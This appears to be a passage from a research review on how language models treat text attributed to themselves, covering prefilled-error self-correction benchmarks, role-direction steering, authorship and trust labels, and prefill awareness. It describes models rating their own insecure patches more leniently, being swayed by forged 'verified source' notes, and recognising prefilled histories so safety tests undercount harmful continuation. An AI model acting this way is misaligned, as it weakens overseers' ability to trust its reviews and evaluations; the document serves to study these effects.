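A chat model keeps no record of what it wrote, so any effect of real authorship must come from the text and its context. The most obvious possible source is how predictable the text is to the model.

G. and Lindsey worked out how this could affect a model as it reads. They measured entropy, which is low when a model is confident about the next token:

$$H = -\sum_v p_v \log p_v$$

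The surprise of a token is $S = -\log p$, where $p$ is the probability the model gave it. When a model samples its own tokens, their average surprise equals the entropy $H$ of its predictions. Text from another author usually has a higher average surprise. A model could therefore detect unfamiliar text by checking whether the surprise keeps exceeding the entropy.

They then added single tokens to a fixed context and measured how the entropy changed at the next position. The results roughly followed

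$$\frac{\Delta H}{H} \approx a\,\frac{S - H}{H} + \beta$$

with $a$ positive, so more surprising tokens made the model less confident. Outside the chat format, $\beta$ was close to zero, and a token with the expected surprise left the entropy about the same. At the start of an assistant reply, $\beta$ was strongly negative, and the same kind of token made the model more confident. The researchers could also raise or lower the entropy by changing the part of the hidden state that tracks surprise, which is evidence that the model uses it.

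Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct had lower entropy, meaning it was more confident, when reading its own responses than when reading those of four other models, whether the text was in an assistant turn, in a user turn or outside any template. The gap was largest in the assistant turn, which resembles the pattern in the code ratings. Each of five models was more confident on its own text than on text from any other source. This difference was almost absent in models with about 2 billion parameters and largest in those with about 70 billion.

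Familiarity also seems to influence explicit claims of authorship. G. had a model write as various characters and then asked it, in its usual assistant role, whether it had written those texts. The greater the extra surprise a character's text caused the assistant, the less often the assistant claimed to have written it (correlation −0.81).

None of these experiments tests whether surprise is related to leniency, because Khullar and colleagues measured only ratings and G. and Lindsey measured only surprise. A study could measure both by having an open-weight model write many patches for the same problem, some typical of it and some that it would rarely produce. All the patches would be on-policy, so if the model was lenient only toward the typical ones, the leniency would depend on familiarity rather than on having produced the text.

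## Whether assistant text is a commitment or just text to continue

Suppose a user asks for the sum of 1 and 1, and the assistant's turn begins "The answer is 3." If the model continues without correcting the error, it may be committed to the sentence as its own claim, or it may only be predicting what usually follows such a sentence. Most answers in its training data contain no retractions, so a continuation that leaves the error uncorrected is likely.

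If a model sticks to an earlier error because it treats assistant text as a commitment, the error should lose its influence when the role marker attributes it to someone else, even at the same point in the conversation. If the model is just continuing the text, anything that makes a correction more likely to come next should weaken the error's influence, even when the marker stays the same. The two explanations are hard to separate because a model that predicts text well will also predict that speakers tend to agree with themselves.

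### The same error in two places

Ken Tsui, an independent researcher, built *Self-Correction Bench* to compare how models respond to the same error in two places. In one version, the user's message contains both the question and the wrong answer, and the model replies in a new turn. In the other, the wrong answer is prefilled at the start of the model's reply, and the model continues from there. In Tsui's example, the model corrects "The answer is 3" when it appears in the user's message, but ends its turn without comment when it appears in the model's own reply.

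The benchmark has 286 trivial questions, 1,313 school math problems with a mistake that GPT-4.1 inserted into the solution, and 448 harder problems with errors that language models really made. The errors are off-policy on purpose. A model may leave its own error alone because it doesn't know better, but if it corrects an error for the user, it has the knowledge to correct the same error in its own reply. Tsui calls the shortfall the self-correction blind spot:

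$$B = 1 - \frac{P(\text{correct answer} \mid \text{error in the model's reply})}{P(\text{correct answer} \mid \text{error in the user's message})}$$

Suppose a model reaches the right answer 80% of the time when the error is in the user's message and 28.4% of the time when the error is in its own reply. Then $B = 1 - 0.284/0.80 = 0.645$, or 64.5%. A value of zero means the model does equally well in both places, and a negative value means it does better with errors in its own reply.

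The average over 14 open-weight models answering without reasoning was also 64.5%, but the models differed widely. On the trivial questions, Llama 4 Scout recovered from 97.6% of the errors in its own reply, while Qwen3-14B recovered from 0.4%. The ratio can make a small difference look large. Llama-3.1-8B has a blind spot of 89% on the harder problems, where it reached the right answer 18.1% of the time after an error by the user and 2.0% of the time after an error in its own reply.

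Tsui also tested two Claude models, whose blind spots averaged 52.5% (Claude 3.5 Haiku) and 41.4% (Claude Sonnet 4).

| Model and problems | Correct, error in user's message | Correct, error in own reply | Blind spot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Haiku, trivial | 82.2% | 69.2% | 15.7% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku, school math | 88.4% | 32.8% | 62.9% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku, harder math | 38.2% | 8.0% | 78.9% |
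| Claude Sonnet 4, trivial | 99.7% | 42.7% | 57.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, school math | 97.4% | 65.5% | 32.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, harder math | 87.7% | 57.6% | 34.4% |

Sonnet 4 had its largest blind spot on the easiest questions, so lack of knowledge can't explain it. Outside researchers can't repeat the test on Anthropic's newer models because those models don't accept prefilled replies.

The formula is uninformative for errors that a model made itself. The test includes only errors that the model left uncorrected, so the numerator is zero and $B$ is always 1. Tsui instead showed these errors to the small models that had made them, but in a user's message, and the models reached the right answer in 4.3 to 10.8% of cases. Tsui treats this as a lower bound on the share of errors the models had the knowledge to catch, although some successes could be lucky second attempts. The 64.5% figure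 describes planted errors and doesn't estimate how often models miss correctable errors in ordinary use.

### Replies that rarely contain corrections

Ordinary fine-tuning data give a model few examples of a reply that reverses itself. Tsui counted words that often introduce a correction, such as "Wait", "But" and "However". In five common datasets for models that don't reason, the median example contained none. In two datasets generated by reasoning models, the medians were 30 and 170. Reasoning traces are much longer, which accounts for some of this difference.

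To test whether the data cause the blind spot, Tsui fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on 5,306 traces that included corrections, and its average blind spot fell by 76.0%. The model improved on math errors even though more than 98% of the traces came from non-mathematical sources, so it probably learned a general habit of correcting rather than new mathematics. On the school problems, the share of errors it corrected in its own reply rose from 1.9% to 36.3%, while the share it corrected in the user's text fell from 65.2% to 55.6%. The second share is the denominator of the blind-spot ratio, so its fall accounts for a little of the drop in that ratio.

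Adding the word "Wait" after the error was an even simpler change that needed no training and cut the blind spot by 89.3%. The table gives the average accuracy of the 14 models.

| Input | Trivial | School math | Harder math |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error in own reply | 49.9% | 18.3% | 20.0% |
| Error in own reply, then "However" | 89.7% | 60.2% | 43.8% |
| Error in own reply, then "But" | 92.2% | 61.1% | 43.0% |
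| Error in own reply, then "Wait" | 95.7% | 79.6% | 50.4% |
| Error in user's message | 91.0% | 88.1% | 62.0% |

This is the best evidence that models treat assistant text as text to continue. The assistant marker and the wrong sentence are the same with or without "Wait", so a model that stood by the sentence because it was marked as its own should still do so when "Wait" is added. Instead, the models went on to correct the error, as text usually does after that word. But "Wait" is also a hint that something is wrong. Every item in the benchmark contained an error, so the results don't show how often the word would make a model abandon a correct answer.

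Reasoning has a similar effect. Qwen3-32B can answer with or without reasoning, using the same weights. Its average accuracy on errors in its own reply was 4.5% without reasoning, 79.3% without reasoning but with "Wait" added, and 89.4% with reasoning. Most of the reasoning models Tsui tested had a small blind spot, and a few had a negative one. On at least one set of problems, several of the reasoning models most often began their continuation with "Wait" or "But".

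### Steering along the conversational-role direction

The hidden states also contain evidence that role matters. Tsui recorded the hidden state $h$ at the last token of each error, averaged the difference between the two versions, and called the result the conversational-role direction $d$. Adding a multiple of $d$ to the hidden state then tests whether the direction affects behavior:

$$d = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left(h^{(i)}_{\text{own reply}} - h^{(i)}_{\text{user}}\right), \qquad h' = h + \alpha d$$

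When $\alpha$ is negative, the edit makes the model's state for an error in its own reply more like its state for an error in the user's message. Tsui applied the edit at layer 13 of Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, using a direction computed only from the school problems.

At $\alpha = -3$, Llama's accuracy on the school problems rose from 1.9% to 25.8%, closing 38% of the gap to its accuracy on the user's errors. On the harder problems it rose from 2.0% to 13.4%, so the direction wasn't specific to the problems it came from. A random direction of the same length had almost no effect on either set. Qwen improved less on the school problems, from 19.0% to 31.4%, but a stronger edit ($\alpha = -5$) raised its accuracy to 60.8%.

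The results on the trivial questions were less clear. Steering raised Llama's accuracy from 13.6% to 48.6%, but steering in the random direction lowered it to zero, so edits of this size were disruptive in themselves. Qwen's blind spot on these questions was too small for the edit to make a clear difference.

With the strongest edit, Llama sometimes wrote a new assistant header before correcting the error, as if its own text had become a user's message. The edit may therefore change the model's representation of whether the previous turn is finished, as well as whose turn it was.

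The word "Wait" barely moves the hidden state along this direction. Its effect was equal to an $\alpha$ of −0.09 in Llama and −0.01 in Qwen, far less than the steering needed to start self-correction. Models can therefore start correcting themselves in at least two ways, and an account based only on roles would explain just one of them.

### A proposed mathematical explanation

Petrova and Vejsiu (2026), in *Spectral Origins of the Self-Correction Blind Spot in Autoregressive Generation*, tried to derive both the blind spot and the effect of "Wait" from how a small disturbance spreads through a model's hidden states. They define

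$$F_T = J_T\, J_{T-1} \cdots J_2\, J_1$$

where the matrix $J_t$ describes how a small change in the hidden state at step $t-1$ alters the state at step $t$. The spectral radius $\rho$ is the largest absolute eigenvalue of $F_T$. If it is below 1, applying $F_T$ again and again eventually shrinks any disturbance to nothing. Petrova and Vejsiu argue that a model has the blind spot exactly when $\rho \geq 1$, and that a word such as "Wait" triggers a correction exactly when its strength $\kappa$, a number from 0 to 1, satisfies

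$$\kappa > \frac{1-\rho}{1+\rho}$$

These two claims don't fit together. If $\rho$ is 0.5, the threshold is 0.33, but the first claim implies that the model has no blind spot to remove. If $\rho$ is 1.5, the model has a blind spot, but the threshold is −0.2, so any word should remove it. The formula therefore can't explain why "Wait" works better than "However".

The proof also assumes the asymmetry it sets out to explain. It treats an error in the model's reply as a disturbance to the hidden states, but an error in the user's message as a fixed token. In Tsui's test, both errors are fixed tokens in the input. Petrova and Vejsiu report a root-mean-square error of 3.2% between their predictions and measured blind spots, but a good fit doesn't fix the argument.

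### Separating role from turn position

Tsui acknowledges that role and turn position change together in this design. An error in the model's reply comes partway through an unfinished turn, while an error in the user's message is in a finished turn, after which the model starts a new one. The conversational-role direction could therefore represent being in the middle of a reply, so Tsui limits the claim to conversational role and doesn't extend it to authorship. The research on the self-index avoided this problem by keeping each description in the same position under every role.

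A test with three conditions could separate the two factors. Let $a$ be the model's accuracy when it has to continue its own unfinished reply after the error. Let $b$ be its accuracy when the error is in a finished assistant turn and the user then asks for the final answer. Let $c$ be its accuracy when that same finished message has the user marker. Then

$$c - a = (b - a) + (c - b)$$

where $b - a$ is the effect of position and $c - b$ is the effect of role. If $a$ were 28.4%, $b$ 70% and $c$ 80%, position would account for 41.6 of the 51.6 points and role for 10.

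Chen, Su and colleagues (2026), in *The Self-Correction Illusion*, ran an experiment close to the comparison between $b$ and $c$. They planted a wrong claim, such as "5 × 16 = 96", in a model's written reasoning and kept 30 math problems on which Qwen2.5-72B continued without correcting it. They then asked the model to audit its reasoning, either immediately or after they had repeated the claim word for word under some role. The score is the share of replies that explicitly identified the claim as wrong.

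| Repeated claim | Replies that identified the error |
|---|---|
| None | 16.7% |
| In the model's own reasoning | 23.3% |
| In a system message, inside a nonsense tag | 30.0% |
| In a user message, with no label | 43.3% |
| In a tool result | 43.3% |
| In a system message, inside a "memory" tag | 70.0% |

Repeating the claim late in the model's own reasoning raised the rate by only 6.7 points, which could be chance. Repeating it in a system memory block raised it by 53.3 points. The number of repetitions and their position were the same, so neither explains the 46.7-point difference, all of which Chen and colleagues attribute to role.

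Most of that difference came from the word "memory", which is closer to an author label than to a role marker, rather than from the system marker. With a nonsense tag in place of "memory", the rate was only 30.0%, about two problems out of 30 above the rate for the copy in the model's own reasoning. The unlabeled user message is a better test of role. Its rate was 20 points higher than that of the copy in the model's reasoning, though it also added a message boundary, which could have contributed.

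Other models responded to different roles. Llama-3.3-70B never identified the error without a repeat. It identified the error 60.0% of the time when the repeat was in a user message, 86.7% in a memory block and 3.3% in a tool result. In 10 of 12 combinations of model and task, at least one change of role made a statistically significant difference. Models that already identified most errors, including some reasoning models, had less room to improve.

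Final answers changed much less. Qwen reached the right answer 76.7% of the time with no repeat and 80.0% with the memory block. A model that stood by the wrong claim would have carried it into its answer. Qwen usually recalculated without mentioning the error, which looks more like continuing past a mistake than defending it. The model can check a claim but doesn't treat a piece of its own reasoning as something to name and reject, an ability Chen and colleagues call "addressability".

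Another of their tests did find a large difference in answers. On problems that Qwen had solved before, it adopted a planted error 83.3% of the time when the error was in its own reasoning, but at most 3.3% of the time when it was in another role. This is hard to reconcile with the audit results, in which the same model usually recovered from errors in its reasoning. The two experiments used different problems, and only the audit controlled for position, so position may have contributed to this result.

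### Errors in finished turns

If being partway through a reply were the whole explanation, errors in finished assistant turns should do no more harm than errors from the user. In *Pigeonholing*, Nam, Chidambaram and colleagues (2026) put wrong answers in either finished assistant turns or user turns, then had GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro write a new reply. On spatial math problems, accuracy fell by an average of 37% after the assistant-turn errors and 39% after the user's errors. On coding problems, it fell by 36% and 45% respectively.

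The similar drops suggest that much of Tsui's blind spot comes from turn position, but the comparison is rough. In the coding test, the models received five assistant turns with mistakes but only one suggestion from the user. The user's error also came with a phrase like "I think the correct answer is", which invites agreement. The similar drops could therefore have different causes.

Some of the loss looks like plain copying. Nam and colleagues gave seven small models graduate-level science questions with four options, after ten assistant turns that all gave the same wrong option. When the models answered incorrectly, they repeated that option 75 to 99% of the time. Picking evenly among the wrong options would have given about 33%. The researchers had chosen the option at random, so the models weren't just repeating mistakes they would have made anyway.

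Models copied correct answers too. On three of five programming problems, Sonnet 4.6 originally wrote 13, 3 and 27 different programs in 50 attempts per problem. After five assistant turns containing one valid solution, it wrote the same program all 50 times. It did almost the same when the user suggested that solution, so the copying didn't depend on the assistant marker.

For opinions, by contrast, the models reversed their usual position on controversial claims in fewer than 5% of replies at baseline, in 18% when the user took the opposite position, and in 28% when an earlier assistant turn did. The model was starting a new reply in every case, so the extra 10 percentage points can't come from continuing an unfinished sentence. Of the study's results, this one best fits commitment, although a model that was only predicting the transcript might also produce replies that agree with the earlier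 assistant turn.

### Error snowballing

Mistakes can also make new mistakes more likely, an effect researchers call snowballing. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, gave models a list of words with a number for each. In every turn, the user named a word and the model added its number to a running total. The researchers then replaced the model's earlier answers with a set in which a chosen share were wrong. The higher that share, the less accurate the model was at turn 100.

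Sinha and colleagues' scoring helps separate commitment from continuation. An answer counted as correct if the model added the new number properly to its previous total, even if that total was wrong. A model that was only committed to its earlier answers would have kept the wrong total and still scored full marks. But the models made new addition errors, as if they were continuing a transcript by someone bad at arithmetic. The researchers suggest a similar explanation, since models are trained to predict likely text. Larger models had the same problem, but models that reasoned before answering did not.

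Simhi, Barez and colleagues (2026), in *Old Habits Die Hard*, measured whether behaviors persist from one turn to the next in conversations that the models generated themselves. They added the probability that a behavior continues in the next turn to the probability that its absence continues. The total would be 1 if the previous turn made no difference, but it averaged 1.31. Refusals persisted most (about 1.58) and factual errors least (about 1.12). On one set of trivia questions, models made a factual error 44% of the time after another error and 32% of the time after a correct answer.

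These conversations put similar questions next to each other, so a model that knows little about a topic would make several errors in a row even if it ignored its earlier answers. The persistence faded when the researchers shuffled the topics, which fits either explanation. The experiment with artificial answers avoids this problem because the researchers set the earlier errors themselves.

Models may respond nearly as well without their full earlier replies. *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?* (2026) tested four models on real conversations and found that replacing the assistant's earlier turns with one-sentence summaries, or keeping only the latest exchange, often worked as well as keeping the full text. These shorter histories used about an eighth of the context. Errors or quirks of style in the full replies sometimes carried over into later turns.

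### Review in a fresh session

If a model's earlier text keeps it from finding errors, a new session should help because it removes the whole history. *Cross-Context Review* tested this with Claude Opus 4.6 on 30 pieces of code, documents and scripts containing 150 planted errors. A single review in the original session did about as well as one in a fresh session, which gives little support to the idea that the model was biased toward its own work.

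A second review in the original session, with the first still visible, gave a clearer result. Its F1 score was 21.7%, compared with 28.6% for the fresh session (p = 0.004). It was also less precise than a single review in the original session, with 21.0% of its reports correct compared with 26.2%. The first review may have influenced the second more than the original work did, but the second reviews also differed from the fresh ones in language, so the cause is uncertain.

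The near-tie between a fresh session and a single review in the original session depends on leaving out one run of single reviews. The paper's revised version excludes that run because most of its recorded findings appeared word for word in the script that wrote the result files. With the run included, the fresh session's advantage would be statistically significant (p = 0.043). Even a reliable advantage wouldn't show whether commitment or continuation caused it, because a fresh session changes the text's role, its position and the amount of history at once.

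## Whether naming the author in words works like a role marker

Researchers can study authorship more directly by leaving a text where it is and changing only the words that name its author. The effect of the "memory" tag in Chen and colleagues' experiment suggests that such words matter.

Experiments that vary the stated author have had mixed results. In two of them, a few words naming the author strongly affected which answer a model chose. In a third, the same kind of statement barely changed how models rated code.

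### Sticking with a first answer

People tend to favor an option more once they have chosen it, which psychologists call choice-supportive bias. In *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change*, Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025) looked for the same bias in language models. They asked Google's Gemma 3 12B two-option questions, such as whether the latitude of Ban Pa Sak is 16.8 or 25.3.

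The researchers then sent a second request, which repeated the question and Gemma's first answer and added a user message with advice attributed to another model. The message stated the adviser's accuracy, from 50% to 100%. The adviser's answer agreed with Gemma's, contradicted it or was left out. The adviser was fictional, so the researchers could choose both its accuracy and its answer.

In half of the conditions, the assistant turn contained Gemma's real first answer, such as "My answer is b". In the other half, the researchers removed the first answer from the model's input by replacing the letter with "xx".

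Gemma changed its answer in 13.1% of cases when its first answer was visible and 32.5% when it was hidden. When the answer was visible, Gemma changed it only after contrary advice. It followed that advice 39.2% of the time, compared with 85.0% when the answer was hidden. Seeing the answer also raised the probability Gemma gave to it by about 0.21, although the model could have worked out everything in it again. Gemma 3 27B, GPT-4o and o1-preview showed gaps of 15 to 25 percentage points.

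Simple copying doesn't explain the gap well. When asked to pick the even number out of two, Gemma changed 8.8% of its own first answers but 74.5% of the wrong answers the researchers had substituted. The gap also persisted with made-up cities whose latitudes were all in the input (17.2% visible, 33.2% hidden), so the model wasn't just favoring text in its input over facts from training.

Kumaran and colleagues then changed the user message to attribute the first answer to another model of similar size. The gap disappeared, with Gemma changing the answer in 33.2% of cases when it was visible and 31.3% when it was hidden.

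The supplement gives the new prompt and lists the key changes, all in the wording of the second user message. It mentions no change to the role of the earlier answer. The answer therefore seems to have stayed in an assistant turn, still beginning with "My", while a later user message attributed it to someone else. If so, the label canceled the effect even though the assistant marker was still there.

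But besides changing the author, the new message described the other model's accuracy as unknown, while giving a figure for the adviser's. Gemma might have ignored the first answer because its reliability was in doubt. That probably isn't the whole explanation, because Gemma was poor at discounting unreliable sources. Even when the adviser was only 50% accurate, no better than chance, Gemma usually followed contrary advice unless its confidence in its own answer was above about 0.77.

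The experiment also can't show the effect of the marker alone, because in the main version both the assistant marker and the words "your original answer" identified Gemma as the author. A version with the marker but no statement about the author would show whether the marker is enough to produce the bias.

### A peer's response labeled as the reader's own

The opposite test is to tell a model that it wrote a text it didn't write in that conversation. Batra, Thukral and colleagues (2026) did this in *Who Convinced Whom?* with multi-agent debates, where several copies of a model answer a question, read each other's responses and revise their own. In each new round, an agent receives its own previous response and those of its peers, each labeled in words as its own or a peer's.

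The researchers swapped the text in the slot labeled as the agent's own opinion with a disagreeing peer's response, without changing the wording of either. They also varied whether the agent's slot came before or after the peers' responses, to separate the effect of the label from that of position.

They measured the logit margin between the peer's answer $Y$ and the agent's previous answer $X$:

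$$m = \log p(Y) - \log p(X)$$

If the margin moves by $\delta$, the odds of one answer against the other change by a factor of $e^{\delta}$. If the two answers were equally likely before, the favored one now has a share of

$$\frac{e^{\delta}}{1+e^{\delta}}$$

The table applies these formulas to the shifts that Batra and colleagues report. The shares ignore any other options in the question.

| Model | Shift from the "own" label | Change in odds | Share from an even choice | Shift from position |
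|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 0.749 | 2.1 times | 68% | −0.019 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.086 | 3.0 times | 75% | 0.024 |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 1.302 | 3.7 times | 79% | −0.032 |

This is a large effect for a few words, about 40 times the effect of position. Familiarity can't easily explain it, because the agents are copies of one model. Both responses are therefore on-policy and should be about equally typical of its style.

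However, the exchange labels the peer's response as the agent's own and the agent's response as a peer's. The shift therefore combines a gain for one text with a loss for the other, and labeling only one text might have a smaller effect.

The response labeled as the agent's own seems to be in ordinary prompt text rather than an assistant turn. Batra and colleagues follow the debate protocol from *Debate or Vote* (2025), whose template puts everything into one prompt: the peers' responses, then the line "This was your most recent opinion:" and the agent's response, and finally the question. If they kept this format, the peers' responses and the one labeled as the agent's own had the same role marker, and only the surrounding words distinguished them.

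*When Identity Skews Debate* (2025) also found that debating models respond differently to an answer depending on whether it is their own or a peer's. It proposes anonymizing the responses by removing the author labels.

### Stated authorship and risk ratings

Khullar and colleagues found that models judged code more leniently when it appeared in their own turn. They also tested whether stating who wrote the code would have the same effect. They put insecure patches in a user message at the start of a new conversation. In one version they attributed the patch to the model doing the rating, in another to a different model, and in a third they named no author.

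For any one model, average harmfulness ratings under these versions typically differed by no more than half a point on a ten-point scale. Ratings fell much further when the model's own patch was in an assistant turn. Instructions such as "judge this fairly" made little difference to the baseline.

The close averages show that the label's wording didn't reproduce the general leniency that came from the conversation's structure. The label may still have affected individual patches, since increases and decreases could cancel out. The lack of a general effect is hard to reconcile with the debate experiment, in which an ownership label on prompt text had a large effect.

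### Notes from a "verified source"

Other experiments vary the stated source of a text but never attribute it to the model reading it. They show how much a label can affect a model in general, though many of these labels also give information about reliability.

Kumar and Chopra (2026), in *Authority Bias in Language Models*, added a short note to trivia questions: "According to the verified source, the answer is [X]", where X was wrong. In seven of eight models, the note changed 45 to 88% of the answers that had been right without it. A factual note in a similar format but without an endorsement changed at most 2.9% in the open-weight models where the researchers tested it. Hedged wording had the weakest effect in every open-weight model, and "verified source" had the strongest.

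Most of the models followed the source more often than a user who claimed to be a domain expert. But those two notes also differed in phrasing, because the user was only "pretty sure". The researchers therefore ran a stricter comparison, in which the prompt attributed the same quoted claim to either a verified expert source or the user. The models still followed the source more often, by 20 percentage points in Qwen3.5-27B, 50 in gpt-oss-20b and 34 in OLMo-3.1-32B.

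Kumar and Chopra also reduced this effect without changing any words. They calculated how the hidden states differed between source notes and user notes, then shifted the states for a source note toward those for a user note, which removed 55 to 61% of the gap. The label therefore affects an internal signal that the models use, much as the role marker does in models with a self-index.

In a related test, removing the direction associated with source notes made models less likely to follow the wrong answer. The rate also fell, by about 20 to 31 points, when the note was in a system message or a block of retrieved text. This suggests that the signal from the label doesn't depend on one particular role.

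Ravikiran and Vohra (2026), in *When Models Defer to Wrong Answers*, found that the kind of source also mattered in multiple-choice questions. Four models switched from the right answer to a wrong option 41.1% of the time when the prompt attributed that option to an expert, and 12.5% of the time when the prompt attributed it to a majority.

A stated record of accuracy can influence a model more than a title. In Batra and colleagues' models, changing a peer's record from poor to strong moved the margin by 0.56 to 1.91 logits, whereas changing the peer from a member of the public to a professor moved it by 0.01 to 0.79. The ownership label's effect was in roughly the same range as the record's, even though every agent was the same model and the label gave no information about accuracy.

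In the same experiment, describing an ordinary peer's record as unknown moved Qwen3.5-9B's margin by only −0.02 compared with no description. If Gemma 3 responds similarly, something other than the phrase "accuracy unknown" removed its choice-supportive bias.

### Trusted and untrusted labels

In *Auditing Provenance Sensitivity in LLM Agent Action Selection*, Liao, Huang and colleagues (2026) studied labels that state whether a source is trusted. They gave models 450 tasks that required a tool call and added a statement to each, labeled as either trusted and current or untrusted and external. The statement's wording and position were the same under both labels.

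Some statements supported the correct action and others competed with it. In one task where the correct action was to exchange items, the supporting statement was that the customer wanted an exchange, and the competing one was that the order should be canceled.

| Added statement | Error rate, trusted label | Error rate, untrusted label | Actions that differed between labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supports the correct action | 5.7% | 6.0% | 1.7% |
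| Competes with it | 12.2% | 9.5% | 5.4% |

The error rate without any added statement was 6.7%. An untrusted competitor therefore raised it about half as much as a trusted one did, so the models used the label but didn't fully ignore text labeled untrusted. Changing a competitor's label altered 0.8% of actions in Qwen3-4B but 15.0% in DeepSeek-V2-Lite.

Liao and colleagues also scored how strongly each model favored the correct action. Removing an existing competitor raised this score by 1.15 log-odds more when the competitor was labeled trusted than when it was labeled untrusted, with nothing else changed. The score sums the log-odds of every token in the tool name or argument, so it isn't directly comparable with the debate margins.

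The prompts included a policy explaining which sources the model could rely on. Without it, changing the label on a competitor still altered 5.1% of actions. The policy made models more accurate overall, but it didn't create their sensitivity to the label.

All of these labels were text in the prompt. None of the statements arrived through a real tool or memory system, so the results don't show whether a model would treat the same information differently under a tool marker.

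### What could explain the disagreement

The table compares several experiments on features that could explain the different results.

| Experiment | Author or source that changed | Task | Rival answer present | Effect of the label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kumaran and colleagues | Reader or another model | Choose an answer | Yes | Removed a 19-point gap |
| Batra and colleagues | Reader or peer | Choose an answer | Yes | Changed odds 2.1 to 3.7 times |
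| Khullar and colleagues | Reader, another model or unstated | Rate one patch | No | Typically under half a point in ten |
| Kumar and Chopra | Verified source or user | Answer a question | Yes | Changed compliance by 20 to 50 points |
| Liao and colleagues | Trusted or untrusted source | Choose an action | Varied | Changed 5.4% of actions with a rival, 1.7% without |

Ratings can respond to a stated source, although the ownership results fit a possible explanation that labels affect choices but not ratings. In *Whom to Trust About the Unseen* (2026), models rated the credibility of obscure, profound-sounding statements attributed to either a scientist or a spiritual leader. The spiritual leader scored higher in ten of twelve combinations of model and prompt format. When the statements used physics vocabulary, the pattern reversed, mainly because the spiritual leader's ratings fell.

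A label can therefore have an effect even when the answer is a rating. Those ratings were about credibility, however, so the speaker's identity was relevant. A security flaw, by contrast, is equally dangerous whoever wrote the code, so a risk rating should ignore the author. The small effect of the label may mean that models handled this part of the task well.

The presence of a rival answer is a more promising explanation. A label can lead a model to favor one of two answers, but a model rating a single patch has no second patch to favor. Liao and colleagues' results support this, since the label affected scores about twice as much when the statement competed with the correct action as when it supported that action. But the competing and supporting statements had different content, so the comparison isn't exact.

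A multiple-choice test by Khullar and colleagues supports the same conclusion. Models rated every option, chose one, and then rated all the options again, tending to rate the one they had chosen more favorably. The task was to give ratings, but the models had competing options to compare. In most versions, however, the model made the choice itself, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of a stated label.

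Naming a text's source can have little effect even when the text conflicts with other information. In *The Memory Trust Gap* (2026), models from 0.6 to 8 billion parameters had to choose between an outdated note and current information. Making the note's source sound official had little effect at any model size, while removing the label that identified it as a note made models rely on it more. *Manufactured Confidence* (2026) found that confident phrasing mattered more than the source when agents decided whether to grant requests. The agents granted about 80% of requests whether the supporting claim had no source, came from a user or came from a forged authority, though one model granted fewer when the claim came from a user.

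Limited room for change could also hide the effect of a label. A shift of 0.75 logits moves an even choice to 68%, but it lowers a 95% preference only to 90%. A label as strong as the one in the debate experiment might therefore barely change the rating of an obviously dangerous patch. This can't be the full explanation, because putting the patch in an assistant turn did change the ratings. At most, it means that clear evidence of danger outweighed the label but not the conversation's structure.

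The evidence is mostly against the idea that a label works only when it agrees with the role marker. Kumaran and colleagues apparently attributed an assistant turn to another model, and Batra and colleagues attributed ordinary prompt text to the reader. Both labels worked despite the mismatch. Khullar and colleagues labeled a patch in a user message as written by the model. The debate experiment had the same kind of mismatch, so the mismatch can't explain why only one of these two labels had a large effect.

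The wider context may still matter, because a debate prompt gives a reason for the model's earlier opinion to appear in the input, while a new conversation that opens with a patch and the statement "you wrote this" does not explain where the patch came from. Researchers could test this by adding a short account of the earlier session to the rating prompt. If the label then lowered the risk ratings, the label's plausibility would be part of the explanation.

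The experiments also used different models. Batra and colleagues tested three small open-weight models, while Khullar and colleagues tested mostly larger commercial ones, which may be less influenced by unsupported claims about authorship. Gemma 3 27B would suit a joint test because it showed choice-supportive bias and Khullar and colleagues also tested it.

In that test, Gemma could choose which of two patches for the same bug to merge, with the label "your patch" on one and then on the other. Gemma could then rate each patch alone under the same labels. If the label affected only the choice between patches, its effect would depend on having a rival patch. Repeating both tasks with the patches in assistant turns would show whether the role marker's effect also depends on a rival. Khullar and colleagues' results for single patches suggest that it does not.

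If this difference is real, developers can't assume that a label will work like a role marker. For example, when a developer follows Anthropic's advice and moves an interrupted reply into a labeled user message, the model might still favor an answer in that text over a competing one, but review the text more strictly than if it were in the model's own turn.

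## Whether a model can tell a prefilled turn from its own

Many experiments on authorship insert text that the model didn't write into an assistant turn, and their results depend on the model treating that text as its own. If a model can detect that it didn't write a turn, the assistant role marker alone doesn't determine whom it treats as the author, and a test built on a prefilled history may not measure what its designers intended.

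This matters most for safety tests. Researchers sometimes give a model a history in which it has apparently begun something harmful, and record how often it carries on. A model that stops may object to the harm, or it may have noticed that the earlier turns weren't its own. Let $c$ be the share of histories it would continue if it took them as its own, $d$ the share it recognizes as inserted, and $c_d$ the share of those that it continues anyway. The test then records

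$$(1-d)\,c + d\,c_d$$

If $c$ is 20%, $d$ is 35% and the model never continues a history it recognizes as prefilled, the test records 13%, which makes the model look safer than it is.

### Three kinds of inserted text

Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, tested whether eight models could tell a prefilled turn from their own, an ability they call prefill awareness. Their main test used 1,527 everyday questions with two options, such as whether the model would choose indie games or blockbusters. They avoided harmful content because a model may refuse to continue a harmful text without suspecting that anyone inserted it. They asked each question in seven wordings and kept those on which the model always chose the same option, which left 652 questions for Claude Opus 4.5.

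They then inserted text in one of three ways. A reasoning prefill was the start of a train of thought that leaned toward one option, cut off mid-sentence for the model to continue. A direct-answer prefill was the first 15 to 30 words of a reply defending that option, also cut off. A past-turn prefill was a complete earlier reply, after which the user asked for one final answer. Outsiders can't prefill Claude's hidden reasoning, so the researchers put its reasoning prefills in the visible reply, after a thinking tag.

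In the main version, the tested model had written the inserted text in response to a separate request that specified which option to favor. The text was therefore on-policy, but the model hadn't generated it in that conversation.

Wang and colleagues measured detection and resistance. To measure detection, they asked the model in a follow-up message whether anyone had inserted some of its earlier text, and it had to answer "me" or "not me" without reasoning first. They counted a model as resisting if its reply ended at a different position from the inserted one, whether or not it reported an insertion.

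### From detection rates to balanced accuracy

When the inserted text opposed its preference, Opus 4.5 detected 34% of the reasoning prefills, 35% of the direct answers and 9% of the past turns. It never disowned a reply that it had really given. Balanced accuracy combines the two kinds of success:

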